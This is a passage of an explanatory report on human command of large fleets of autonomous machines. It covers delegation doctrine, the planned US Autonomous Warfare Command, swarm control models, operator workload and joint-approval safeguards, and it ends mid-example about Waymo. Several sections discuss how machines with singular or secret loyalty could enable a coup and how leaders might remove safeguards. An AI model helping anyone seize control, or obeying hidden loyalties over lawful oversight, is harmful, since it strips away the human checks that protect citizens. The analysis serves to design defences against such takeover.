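# Delegating, revoking and handing over human command of large fleets of autonomous machines

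## What it means to put many machines under human command

Human command of autonomous machines is the set of arrangements by which people direct, limit and answer for machines that can carry out tasks without anyone steering them. The machines may be armed drones, driverless taxis or software agents that act over a computer network. Nobody can steer a thousand drones by hand, so a commander has to grant authority to subordinates, who in turn leave some decisions to the machines. Armed forces have long practice in delegating to people but little in delegating to machines, which is arriving fast. In *The Question of Swarms Control*, Verbruggen (2019) thought operational military swarms were still a few decades away. Ukraine was already using drone swarm systems by September 2026, according to *NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026).

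Command of a fleet can fail in two opposite ways. Machines may escape lawful command, for example because of a fault or because an enemy has taken over the radio link. They may also be too obedient to particular people. Singular loyalty means open obedience to one person or small group above law and institutions, while secret loyalty means hidden obedience to someone outside the declared chain of command. Tighter control from the top is the obvious guard against escape, but it would also help a usurper who took over that control.

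### A fleet of 1,000 machines

Suppose a state owns 1,000 machines, which make up a single fleet whether or not they ever act together. The top authority is the one person or body from whom every other right to command the fleet derives. Under it are five commanders, each of whom holds delegated authority over 200 machines and answers for their use. Each commander has ten operators, and each operator directs or supervises 20 machines during a shift. If the top authority is a single person, 56 people are in charge of the fleet at any moment.

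These numbers are somewhat ahead of practice. *Swarms of autonomous AI drones could soon become a mass weapon* (Karpenko, 2026), a Russian state broadcaster's summary of a report in *The Times*, says at least six European firms have tested systems in which one person controls 18 drones. It also says US contractors have demonstrated networks of more than 100 machines and the Pentagon is working towards 500. Even if the software allows one person to direct 20 machines, that person may not be able to do so properly.

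Command, control, authority and responsibility overlap in ordinary speech, but in a fleet of autonomous machines someone can have one without the others. The US Department of the Army's manual *Mission Command* (2019) defines authority as the right and power to judge, act or command. Command is the lawful authority that a commander has over subordinates through rank or assignment, and it belongs to a person, never to a headquarters. Control is the regulation of forces to accomplish the mission as the commander intends, which requires direction to subordinates and feedback from them. Commanders therefore lose control, but not command, when their radio links fail, and a thief who has the right codes can control the machines without any authority to do so.

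Responsibility is the duty to answer for what happens. Commanders can delegate authority but, under the Army's rule, not responsibility. If an operator sends 20 machines to the wrong village, the operator answers to the commander for how they used their delegated authority, and the commander still answers to their own superiors for the operator and the machines.

### Approving, supervising and setting the task

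A person can approve each action before a machine takes it, let the machines act but keep the power to stop them, or set a task and its limits in advance and leave the machines to it. Academic writers call the first arrangement a human "in the loop" and the second a human "on the loop". The Pentagon's nearest terms are semi-autonomous and operator-supervised, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) explains. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator intervention.

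The US Department of Defense requires that autonomous weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the US government has deliberately left "appropriate" to depend on circumstances. Officials often cite a US rule that a human must be in the loop, but no such rule exists, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

The level of human involvement depends partly on the machine and partly on its owner's choices. Anduril, a US arms maker, sells a drone called the Altius that can run a whole mission by itself. The company has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each engagement, which puts the operator in the loop. The same hardware could run at any of the levels, and a change of policy or a software setting could quickly switch it between them.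 Inspecting the machine alone is therefore not enough to establish how much control the operator has.

An operator's approval is also limited in space and time. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article, describes a demonstration on a Maryland farm in which an operator picked five patches of pixels on a camera image of a tank, lifted a safety cover and pressed one button. That one decision covered five drones, which then flew the last 200 metres to the tank on their own. Each was locked to its patch and would have followed the tank if it had moved.

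Just Security describes a harder case in which a brigade sends a swarm against a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt them one by one. If it may, somebody who thought they were approving an action has in effect set a task in advance, and it is also unclear how far that person is accountable for an unlawful strike that follows.

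### How armies delegate

Armies have long had to deal with orders that go out of date. The US Army does this by ordering the result and leaving the method open, an approach it took from nineteenth-century Prussian practice. A commander writes a short statement of intent that gives the purpose of the operation and the conditions that should hold at the end. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. The statement also sets limits on improvisation. Within those limits, the Department of the Army requires subordinates to improvise when the plan no longer fits the situation, and to report back when they can. The amount of freedom they get varies. The landing phase of an air assault needs tight control, while a pursuit needs little, and there are some decisions the commander never delegates.

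In the manual's best illustration, Ulysses Grant wrote to William Sherman in April 1864, telling him to break up Johnston's Confederate army and get as far into enemy country as he could, destroying resources for war. Grant left the plan to Sherman but asked to see it. Sherman replied within the week with his plan and restated the purpose in his own words, including that Johnston must be kept too busy to send troops elsewhere. This let Grant check that Sherman had understood him before anyone marched.

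In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller proposed extending this relationship to unmanned vehicles, with the supervisor keeping overall responsibility. Under this proposal, a supervisor can delegate by stating a goal, a plan, things to avoid, things that must happen along the way, or a policy, which ranks outcomes from better to worse for situations nobody can foresee. An operator in the example might tell 20 machines to survey a valley (goal), stay out of a neighbour's airspace (avoid), pass a certain point on the way home (must happen), and lose a machine rather than fly low over houses (policy).

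Miller's prototype worked like a sports team's playbook. The user chose "airfield denial" and supplied a target, a base, a staging point and a rendezvous, and the software worked out the rest. As few as five selections could produce a full plan for several aircraft. If the targets lay beyond the aircraft's fuel range, the planner reported that it could not comply. That report does part of what Sherman's reply did, but it shows only whether a plan is feasible, not whether it serves the supervisor's purpose.

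### What changes when the subordinates are machines

A lieutenant who fills in the rest of an order uses their own judgment, which the commander has had some chance to assess, but when a machine does so, much of the judgment belongs to whoever designed it, perhaps years before. Verbruggen relays a comparison of two US missile defence systems that shows the difference. Commanders of the Aegis naval system write new rules and limits for each mission, and somebody must insert a physical key before a missile can fire, so the system's behaviour reflects the mission commander's intent. Operators of the Patriot system choose among a few pre-programmed modes, so its behaviour reflects more of the intent of its designers and testers.

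Orders to people also rely on much that nobody writes down. Enloe observes in *Designing for Doctrine* that a pilot without satellite navigation can follow a coastline, and that nobody has to tell a pilot in formation not to hit the leader. A machine can do these things only if someone put them in its specification. The same is true of restraint. Soldiers may balk at an order to fire on a crowd, or desert, but machines will do neither unless their makers have built in some condition under which they stop.

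The ease of copying machines matters as much as their obedience. Once engineers have one good machine, they can make a thousand and improve them all in an afternoon, but they also copy its faults. Suppose each of 1,000 subordinates has a 1 in 100 chance of mistaking an ambulance for a military truck in some unusual light. If the errors are independent, about ten will make the mistake, and the odds of even thirty doing so are negligible. If all 1,000 run the same software in the same conditions, there is a 99 in 100 chance that none of them errs and a 1 in 100 chance that all of them do. The average is ten in both cases, but a commander can plan around ten errors, whereas a thousand at once is a catastrophe. Even a long clean record is little evidence that this won't happen.

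Speed also removes the safeguard of passing an order through many people, any of whom may question it, as happens in a human army. The Army distinguishes the official authority that comes with rank from the personal authority that subordinates grant to a leader they trust. Official authority alone is rarely enough to command people well, but it may be entirely enough to command machines. If the software lets the top authority address all 1,000 machines directly, the other 55 people in the example are no longer in the chain, and their distrust can't slow an order.

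### Four command models for swarms

Verbruggen uses "swarm" to mean a group of machines that interact and work as a collective, so that the operator steers the group or part of it rather than each machine. A fleet need not be a swarm. In a fleet of 1,000, one operator's 20 machines might form a swarm while the other 980 do unrelated work. In *Commanding the Swarm*, Scharre (2015) set out four ways to organise a swarm, and Verbruggen uses the same four.

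Under central control, as in drone light shows, one planner gathers data from every machine and sends each its own task. The planner has information about the whole fleet, so it quickly finds a good-enough plan, and people can roughly predict what the machines will do. But sending data to the planner and orders back takes bandwidth and delays any response to unexpected events, and losing the planner can stop the whole fleet.

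Hierarchical control puts squad-level controllers between the planner and the machines. A squad can then react to a local change without waiting for the planner, but it is somewhat harder to predict what each machine will do. This arrangement still needs good communication links between the layers.

In coordination by consensus, the machines decide together which machine does what, by voting or by auction. Each might bid its distance from a target, with the nearest taking the job. This works over weak communication links, but rounds of bidding take time, and an operator may be able to predict that some machine will take the job but not which one.

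In emergent coordination, each machine reacts to its neighbours, as birds do in a flock, without a planner or negotiation. Craig Reynolds's "boids" model produces flocking from three rules for avoiding collisions, matching velocity and staying near the others. The machines react quickly, and jamming does not affect those that coordinate only by observing one another. But they can take many iterations to find the best solution to a problem, and their specific actions are harder to predict than under other forms of coordination.

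Enloe wants air forces to move towards this last model, arguing that war is chaotic, links fail, and execution may not need to be precise. The argument is persuasive about survival in battle but weaker about command, because a person who cannot say what 20 armed machines are likely to do is badly placed to judge whether sending them is lawful. Scharre notes that an enemy cannot hijack a whole swarm that has no central controller. The swarm's lawful commander may also struggle to recall it unless every machine can receive the order itself. Designers can mix the models. Scharre, for example, suggests emergent coordination for close-in tactics, a central planner for the larger grouping, and people for strategy.

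### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear forces faced an extreme version of these choices decades ago. Peter Feaver, a political scientist who studies civil-military relations, called it the always/never dilemma and described it to the US Senate in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Feaver, 2017). The weapons must always work on a valid order, even after a devastating attack, because an enemy who thought a first strike could disable them would have reason to strike first. They must also never go off by accident or without authority. Measures that help meet one requirement tend to make the other harder to meet. For example, giving lower commanders advance permission to fire makes the force harder to paralyse, but it also increases the number of people who might fire wrongly. Feaver thinks there is no single right balance and that governments must keep adjusting it.

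Feaver distinguishes between the hardware, the rules about who holds the codes, and the people who apply those rules. The hardware includes permissive action links, which keep a warhead inert until someone enters a code. He thinks the people matter most, and that the more tightly leaders restrict subordinates, the more reason subordinates have to invent workarounds that their leaders do not know about. If the top authority in the example insisted on approving every launch in person, some of the 50 operators might well share a password. Even so, Feaver reports that every generation of leaders has thought it foolhardy to remove people from the launch sequence, although the technology to do so has existed for decades.

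A single drone can do far less harm than a warhead, so a fleet can tolerate more error per machine, but not an error that all 1,000 machines share. The word "valid" is also ambiguous. In the magazine War on the Rocks, the "never" half of the dilemma rules out any use without a legal order, which is stricter than requiring a correct code. Machines that check only the code will reject a thief but still obey a rightful holder who gives a criminal order.

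### The tasks

Whoever sets up the fleet of 1,000, or has to judge it, faces these tasks:

- Deciding who holds top authority, a live issue in the United States, where Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in autumn 2026 and, as Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports, an internal memo has since set deadlines for it.
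- Working out whether one operator can direct 20 machines, or five, or 200.
- Delegation: granting limited authority to the five commanders, the 50 operators and the machines themselves.
- Keeping everyone else, from enemies to insiders, from commanding the machines.
- Deciding which orders the machines must refuse, whoever gives them.
- Revocation: withdrawing authority from a commander, along with whatever that commander has passed on.
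- Settling in advance what 20 machines do when their operator's link goes dead.
- Handover: moving control from one operator or control station to the next without a gap or an overlap.
- Succession: replacing a commander or top authority who has died, lost office or lost legitimacy, including when two people claim the post.
- Establishing afterwards who gave which order, and who answers for the result.

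## Deciding who holds top authority over the fleet

A state that owns 1,000 armed machines can put one person in charge of all of them. It can divide them among independent commands, creating several smaller fleets, each with its own top authority. It can keep one fleet and require joint approval, so that an order is valid only if at least k of n named people approve it. Or it can leave command with one person and give a court or legislature a veto over certain orders. A state can also combine these arrangements, for instance by letting one person command everyday operations and requiring joint approval for the few orders that could threaten the state itself.

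Many states already give one person formal authority over all their military machines. The US president is commander-in-chief, so every American general's authority over machines derives from the president. US military machines therefore form one fleet in the sense used here, however many headquarters share them. The practical choice is how many people to put in the chain of command between the president and the machines, and whether any of them can stop an order.

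### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is trying to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 at Quantico, a Marine Corps base in Virginia. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it will have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", which presumably means some of the powers to buy equipment and train people that normally belong to the Army, Navy and Air Force. Hegseth wants to "fuse procurement with operations" and to move decisions and money closer to frontline units. A small team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the new command. Its leaders, who report directly to Hegseth, are Owen West, on leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL.

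Their memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, set four dates:

- 4 December 2026 for sending guidance to the forces and instructing the services on career fields in robotics
- 31 December for conferring with Congress about the command's powers
- 7 January 2027 for sending President Trump a nominee for commander
- 1 October 2027 for initial operational capability, the point at which a new organisation can start doing its job

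The command's funding is less certain than its schedule. The Pentagon has requested $74 billion for drone and counter-drone technology as part of an attempt to triple spending on autonomous warfare, according to Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. But Myers's *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (2026) reports that the command's start-up money is to come from a separate budget bill whose passage is in doubt.

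It is still unclear whether the command would direct machines in combat or supply them to commanders who do. Most of the evidence suggests it would supply them. The mission the Pentagon approved is mainly to build and sustain unmanned capabilities with industry, although it also includes the phrase "deliver persistent combat power". A Senate bill for a very similar command would give its head authority over "all functions" related to such machines, including their "operational employment through other combatant commands". The Air & Space Forces Association's *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026) quotes this clause and objects to it. On a natural reading, a regional commander would give the combat orders, and the new command would provide the machines, training and doctrine. But "all functions" is broad enough for an ambitious head of the new command to argue otherwise.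 Congress has a clearer model for a command that fights. Under the U.S. Code's *Unified combatant command for cyber operations*, Cyber Command's principal mission is to "direct, synchronize, and coordinate" military planning and operations in cyberspace.

A supplier can hold a great deal of power without giving combat orders. If the new command chose and updated the software for every service's drones, whoever controlled that command could change how drones under all the other commanders behave.

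Congress had not authorised the command when West and Strasiser wrote their memo. The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a similar one, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command, in June 2026 as part of the annual defence bill, by 18 votes to 9. Committee staff, quoted in Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026), said it would have some powers over testing and "limited acquisition authorities", which sounds like less than Hegseth wants. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the command as mandatory, but the committee's own summary, which is the better authority on the bill, uses the word "permitting".

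A vote to open debate on the defence bill in the full Senate failed on 14 July, with 50 in favour and 46 against (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). Congress was still working on the bill on 8 December, the date printed on the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

Vincent reports that a new unified combatant command needs authorisation by statute, but West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not legislate, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He can delegate only the authorities he already has, so this fallback would probably produce a weaker headquarters than the one he announced, and Congress would have less say over it.

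### Arguments over a single command

The Senate committee was persuaded mostly by how quickly warfare was changing. A staff member told Breaking Defense that members thought this pace required "some measure of centralization". But they saw this as partly temporary, since they expected the services to take over raising and training drone units at some point.

Another argument for the command is that it would standardise how all the services use unmanned systems in combat. Senator Roger Wicker, the committee's chairman, made this argument, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Critics slam idea to create US combatant command for robots*. Two fleets with no shared command could easily jam each other's radio links, or each send 20 machines after the same truck.

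Clear responsibility may be the best reason to have a single head, because US commands already overlap. U.S. Southern Command, a regional headquarters, set up its own drone command in April 2026, confusingly giving it the same name as the new joint command (U.S. Southern Command, *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The Army created another in October (Demarest, *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*, 2026). Hegseth said each service will also set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Suppose an Army drone on loan to Southern Command, running software that the joint command approved, sinks a fishing boat. Investigators would have to question three headquarters, and each could plausibly blame the other two. If one person had authority over all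 three, at least that person could not shift responsibility to someone else.

Opponents mostly argue that a single command would make US forces worse at fighting. The Air & Space Forces Association, which promotes the interests of the US Air Force, wants engineers to develop drones alongside the crewed aircraft, submarines and tanks that will work with them. Its letter quotes David Deptula, a retired general, who thinks that a command organised around one kind of machine would separate drones from the commanders "responsible for the outcome of the fight". A Pacific commander who needed 200 more drones during a battle might have to ask another four-star officer for them, and an enemy could exploit the delay. Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, told Responsible Statecraft that many robots will become part of a soldier's personal equipment, which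 makes them poorly suited to central control. Other critics expect the command to duplicate work and to lobby for robots whether or not they are needed.

Some of these critics have a stake in the outcome. The Air Force has aircraft programmes to protect, and weapons contractors help fund Deptula's institute. But Deptula's objection is a good one if the new command keeps control of the machines during a battle, and much weaker if it hands them over to the commander on the spot. The case for a single command is therefore stronger for standards, testing and supply than for combat orders.

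*Automation and the Future of Command and Control* also warns that faster technology may concentrate command at the top, to the detriment of the troops below. Networks already let political leaders control a battlefield in real time, down to the smallest units. The paper's concern is losing battles rather than a leader bypassing the chain of command.

### Soldiers as a check on rulers

The main case for dispersing command comes from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to seize a state. They begin by noting that even dictators depend on other people, including soldiers, civil servants and workers. Anyone staging a coup must persuade soldiers to take part. This rarely works in mature democracies, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.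 That expectation matters as much as the loyalty, because a battalion has little reason to join a coup if it thinks the rest of the army will stay in barracks or fight back.

Machines that fully replace soldiers would remove this obstacle if they were loyal only to one leader, who would then not need to persuade anyone. Resistance afterwards would also be weaker, because strikes and civil disobedience work by withholding labour that machines could supply. The leader could eventually replace even the allies who had helped.

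Singular loyalty can arise without a plot. In one of Forethought's scenarios, tension with a rival power is rising and officials are buying robots to replace soldiers. The head of state makes the reasonable demand that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers are in a hurry, so they train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but leave it unclear which comes first when the two conflict. The resulting force will carry out some illegal orders, although nobody decided that it should. How machines could recognise and refuse such orders is a separate problem.

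The argument, made in April 2025, is about AI that surpasses top human experts and robots that can do everything a soldier does, which would be much more capable than most of today's drones. If a drone needs people to arm, charge and repair it, those people can refuse. But partial automation can still be dangerous, because a coup does not need a whole army.

They propose that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and adopt a rule that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. The rule is workable if it limits control but not legal authority, since taken literally it seems incompatible with having a commander-in-chief, who has authority over everything. In the fleet of 1,000, the top authority could give orders to the five commanders, and each machine would accept orders only from its own commander and operators. The top authority would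 still command the whole fleet, but could use it only through people, who might refuse.

### How many machines are enough for a coup

There is no established way to calculate how large a force is enough to seize power. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The number needed therefore depends more on who can resist that day than on the size of the army.

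Davidson has offered a rough figure of 10,000 drones. A battalion commonly has 500 to 1,000 soldiers, so that is roughly three to seven drones for each soldier in three battalions. This makes the figure plausible but little more. A small drone can kill people but cannot guard prisoners or occupy a ministry overnight, so 10,000 of them may be too few on their own. Ground robots that could do those jobs would reduce the number of drones needed, as would a few hundred human supporters.

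A government could run war games to better estimate how many machines a coup would take. One team would attempt a simulated coup with 500 machines, then 1,000, then 2,000, against whatever police and troops could realistically reach the capital in time. The cap on how many machines one person can command would then be a fraction of the smallest number that succeeded, because people can conspire. If a coup takes 10,000 machines, two people could carry it out under a cap of 5,000, but it would take ten under a cap of 1,000, and a group of ten is much more likely to include someone who reveals the plot.

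A large state would have to divide control over its machines, because it cannot stay safe simply by owning few of them. If the Pentagon spent 1% of its $74 billion request on armed drones at $10,000 each, it would have 74,000, more than seven times Davidson's figure.

The cap also has to count the right things:

- Machines that a person can direct through software count in full, whoever they nominally belong to.
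- Machines under subordinates who can refuse should count for less.
- A software update that makes each machine twice as effective should halve the cap.

A bare number written into law would go out of date quickly, so it would need regular review.

The estimate of how many machines a coup takes also determines whether dividing a fleet helps. Suppose the head of a 1,000-machine fleet has a 10% chance of being corrupt, and the state could instead appoint five independent heads of 200 machines each, each with the same chance of being corrupt. If a coup takes 600 machines, at least three of the five must be corrupt, and the risk falls from 10% to below 1%. If a coup takes only 200 machines, one corrupt head is enough, and the risk rises to 41% unless the other four fleets can stop the one that rebels.

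### What joint approval achieves

Under joint approval, several people share authority over the whole fleet, and a set number of them must agree to each order. Suppose any three members of a panel of five can approve an order, and each member has a 10% chance of being corruptible, independently of the rest. There are ten ways to pick three members out of five. The chance that a particular three are corruptible and the other two are not is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.081%, so the chance of exactly three corruptible members is 0.81%. The chance of exactly four is 0.045%, and the chance of all five is 0.001%. The chance that at least three are corruptible is therefore about 0.86%, compared with 10% for a single head.

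The panel is also easier to reach than a single head. If each person is absent 10% of the time, a single head is available 90% of the time. The panel is unavailable only when three or more of its five members are absent at once, which by the same arithmetic happens 0.86% of the time, so it is available 99.1% of the time. Safeguards rarely improve both security and availability. This one does because three is a bare majority of five, whereas other thresholds trade one against the other.

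| Approvals needed, out of five | Chance that corrupt members can approve an order | Chance that enough members are available | Chance of capture if there is also a 5% chance that one patron controls all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | over 99.9% | 44% |
| 2 | 8.1% | over 99.9% | 12.7% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 99.1% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 91.9% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 59.0% | 5.0% |

The last column shows how much the panel's safety depends on its members being independent. If there is a 5% chance that all five answer to the same patron, the risk under the three-of-five rule is that 5%, plus 0.86% of the remaining 95%, or about 5.8% in all, which removes most of the panel's benefit. Requiring four approvals barely helps, because a patron who controls all five members can still get four approvals, and it lowers availability by seven percentage points. If the chance of a common patron is above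 about 9%, the panel is no safer than the single head it replaced.

The 10% figures are only illustrative, since nobody can measure how corruptible a general is. But under any reasonable numbers, once three approvals are required, effort is better spent on keeping the members independent than on adding signatures. In practice, independence means that different people appoint the members, the leader cannot dismiss them, and they don't all depend on one intelligence briefing, because a false report could mislead five honest members with the same effect as if they had been captured. Members can also become unreachable at the same time. If there is a 5% chance that a single attack or network failure cuts off all five, availability falls from 99.1% to about 94%.

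A court or legislature could supply the independence that a panel of officials lacks. Suppose an order also needs the consent of a court that has its own 10% chance of being corrupt, unconnected to the patron. The risk of capture then falls from 5.8% to about 0.6%. Requiring more signatures from the original five could not reduce it that far. If the court is also unavailable 10% of the time, the panel and court together can act 89% of the time, slightly less often than one person alone. A real court would probably be unavailable more often than that, because courts sit in the daytime and expect to hear arguments.

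An outside veto, such as one held by a court, suits decisions that can wait a day or a week, such as raising the cap on how many machines one person may direct. A veto over individual strikes would be too slow to be useful in most battles. Any outside veto also needs some technical enforcement. If the machines will act without the court's consent, the veto works only as long as the leader chooses to respect it, so it would not stop a leader who is staging a coup.

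### Deadlock, delay and leaders who remove safeguards

Panel members who can be reached may still disagree. Suppose each member is absent one time in ten and, when present, mistakenly rejects a sound order one time in five. The chance that a sound order gets the three approvals it needs falls from 99.1%, with absences alone, to about 86%. A single head with the same faults would approve it only 72% of the time, so the panel is still more reliable, provided that its members' mistakes are independent. A political split, in which three members oppose everything the other two want, is worse and can last for months. The fleet therefore needs a rule, set beforehand, for what it does when the panel is deadlocked. For an armed force, the safest default is probably to continue existing defensive tasks, since grounding the fleet would give an enemy a reason to divide the panel.

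Delay is the more serious objection. A missile attack may leave a few minutes to respond, and three people in three places may not all read the same message in that time. The best reply is to keep the panel out of battlefield decisions. Commanders would fight under standing authority, within limits of place, target and number, and the panel would approve only orders that change those limits or send armed machines into the state's own cities. But plotters will try to fit a coup inside the standing authority, for example by moving machines towards the capital 50 at a time, supposedly for exercises. The limit on number therefore has to apply to the total in an area, whichever orders brought the machines there.

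This reply is weakest for emergencies, when governments usually want a way round slow procedures and Forethought expects the least scrutiny. An emergency power limited to 200 machines would let the state start defending itself without giving anyone command of the whole fleet.

A leader could also remove the safeguards. Forethought concedes that this is a real risk but gives several replies. Some safeguards, such as government oversight and terms of service that the supplier enforces technically, cannot be removed by any one person. Others are harder to attack if they cause little inconvenience and people understand why they exist. Leaders may also never think seriously about seizing power unless they see a clear opportunity, so a safeguard can work by keeping the idea from occurring to them. And leaders who do not know who will hold power next have a selfish reason to want limits on it.

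These replies are fairly convincing for a country where the leader faces a hostile legislature or an independent supplier. They are much less convincing where one party controls the legislature and the supplier depends on the government for its income. Even when Congress can refuse, it does not always want to. Breaking Defense reports that the Senate committee that approved the new drone command also debated amendments to tighten oversight of the Pentagon's leadership, and that these failed.

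Safeguards that a leader can remove still offer some protection if removing them takes time and other people notice. If a leader must first dismiss three panel members, or order engineers to rewrite the software that checks approvals, then soldiers, judges and legislators can react before the leader gains sole control of the machines. This requires changing the panel to be at least as hard as winning its approval. If the leader can appoint three new members in an afternoon, the three-of-five rule gives no more protection than having one person in charge.

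## Working out how many machines one person can direct

Each operator in the example fleet directs 20 machines, but so far nothing has shown that a person can do this well. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating high-stakes operations, notes that US civil rules allow one person to fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver. Whether 20 is reasonable depends on how long a machine can safely go without attention and how much attention it then needs.

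### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate at once "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it does well unattended. Interaction time is how long the operator then spends on it before it can go on alone. The formula is:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

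If a drone flies well for 95 seconds unattended and then needs 5 seconds of attention, fan-out is 95 ÷ 5 + 1 = 20. The operator spends 5 seconds on one drone, then 5 seconds on each of the other 19, and returns to the first just as its 95 seconds run out. The "plus one" is the drone the operator is dealing with.

This is an upper limit, since it leaves the operator no time to think, rest or switch between drones. It is also sensitive to small changes, and falls to about ten if each drone needs 10 seconds of attention instead of 5. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea on simulated robots searching an area and found that the benefit of adding robots tailed off after about eight. They expected that number to depend heavily on the task, and *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) found some tasks in which the benefit did not tail off.

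Waiting lowers the number further. A drone may wait while the operator works out its problem, while the operator is busy with other drones, or because the operator has not yet responded to a new situation (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009, *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*). *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added these waits to a simulation, and the predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67%, mostly because operators lost track of what was happening. Even with highly automated drones that needed the operator only for exceptions, it fell by 36%. A prediction of 20 machines would drop to about seven with the larger cut and 13 with the smaller.

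### Requests that need judgement

Machines also need the operator to make decisions, such as whether a truck is a lawful target. Suppose each of the 20 machines raises one request every ten minutes, and the operator takes 30 seconds to judge it. These requests alone would fill the operator's time, which the routine 5-second checks already fill. Each machine takes up 5% of the operator's time for checks and another 5% for requests, so an operator who does both can handle at most ten machines.

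Requests also bunch together. The table below is for an operator who only answers requests, assuming that requests arrive at random, that each takes exactly 30 seconds to answer, and that machines keep working and sending requests while they wait.

| Machines | Share of the operator's time | Average wait before the operator opens a request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 15 seconds |
| 16 | 80% | 1 minute |
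| 18 | 90% | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| 19 | 95% | 4 minutes 45 seconds |
| 20 | 100% | grows without limit |

On a day with twice as many requests, 20 machines would send 240 an hour. The operator could answer 120 of them, and the other 120 would still be unread at the end of the hour.

### What field trials have found

The best field evidence comes from OFFSET, a swarm programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) covers one team in the programme's last exercise, held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Two people took turns commanding a mixed swarm of small drones and ground robots through a virtual-reality headset. As in Miller's playbook, the commander usually picked a tactic, such as surveying a building, and the software chose suitable vehicles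 nearby.

Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. Every five seconds an algorithm turned these into a workload score out of 100, with 60 or more counted as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable scores, about 3%, were that high. The commanders completed their missions, and Adams and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title.

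Workload was sometimes much higher than the average. On 16 November, with official visitors watching, the team tried to launch all 91 of its real vehicles at once and keep as many as possible moving. During this 35-minute period, 16% of the scores indicated overload, compared with under 5% for the rest of the shift. The longest unbroken overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds and came the next day, when the radio network kept failing and the swarm consisted of only 30 simulated vehicles.

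Both commanders found it hard work to pick individual vehicles by hand. One had to do so because the software was mixing real and simulated drones, and a wrong choice could have launched a real one near the safety crew. The same commander recalled "flying blind" when position data arrived at least half a minute late. The number of machines seems to have mattered less than whether the automation and radio links worked.

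The trial is weak evidence that one soldier could direct 100 armed machines. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project since 2017. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety and relayed messages for them. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET crew with five separate roles, in which the commander set the goals and an operator turned them into orders for the swarm. The headset had no eye tracker, so visual workload, which is probably a large part of the total, was estimated from a model of one person supervising one large aircraft.

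The most important limitation for an armed fleet is that printed tags stood in for enemies and civilians, so nobody had to decide from a blurred image whether a man was carrying a rifle or a shovel. Adams and colleagues expect that less reliable recognition, or even a few live video feeds, would add to the commanders' workload. Another limitation is that they measured workload, which is weak evidence of how good the commanders' decisions were.

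The number was lower in a newer study of work that needs closer attention. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had six professional drone pilots supervise up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The pilots could keep track of five to ten. With more than that, they shifted towards waiting for alerts and reacting to them. This was a small simulator study, but the shift would be dangerous with armed machines, because an operator who only reacts to alerts will miss any mistake that the software has not flagged.

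Recent military figures are higher, such as the 18 drones per person in the European tests. But news accounts of these systems give the number of drones and no measure of the operator's workload or of the errors the operator missed.

### When the whole fleet asks at once

These calculations assume that each machine's requests for help are independent of the others'. That assumption failed in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer.

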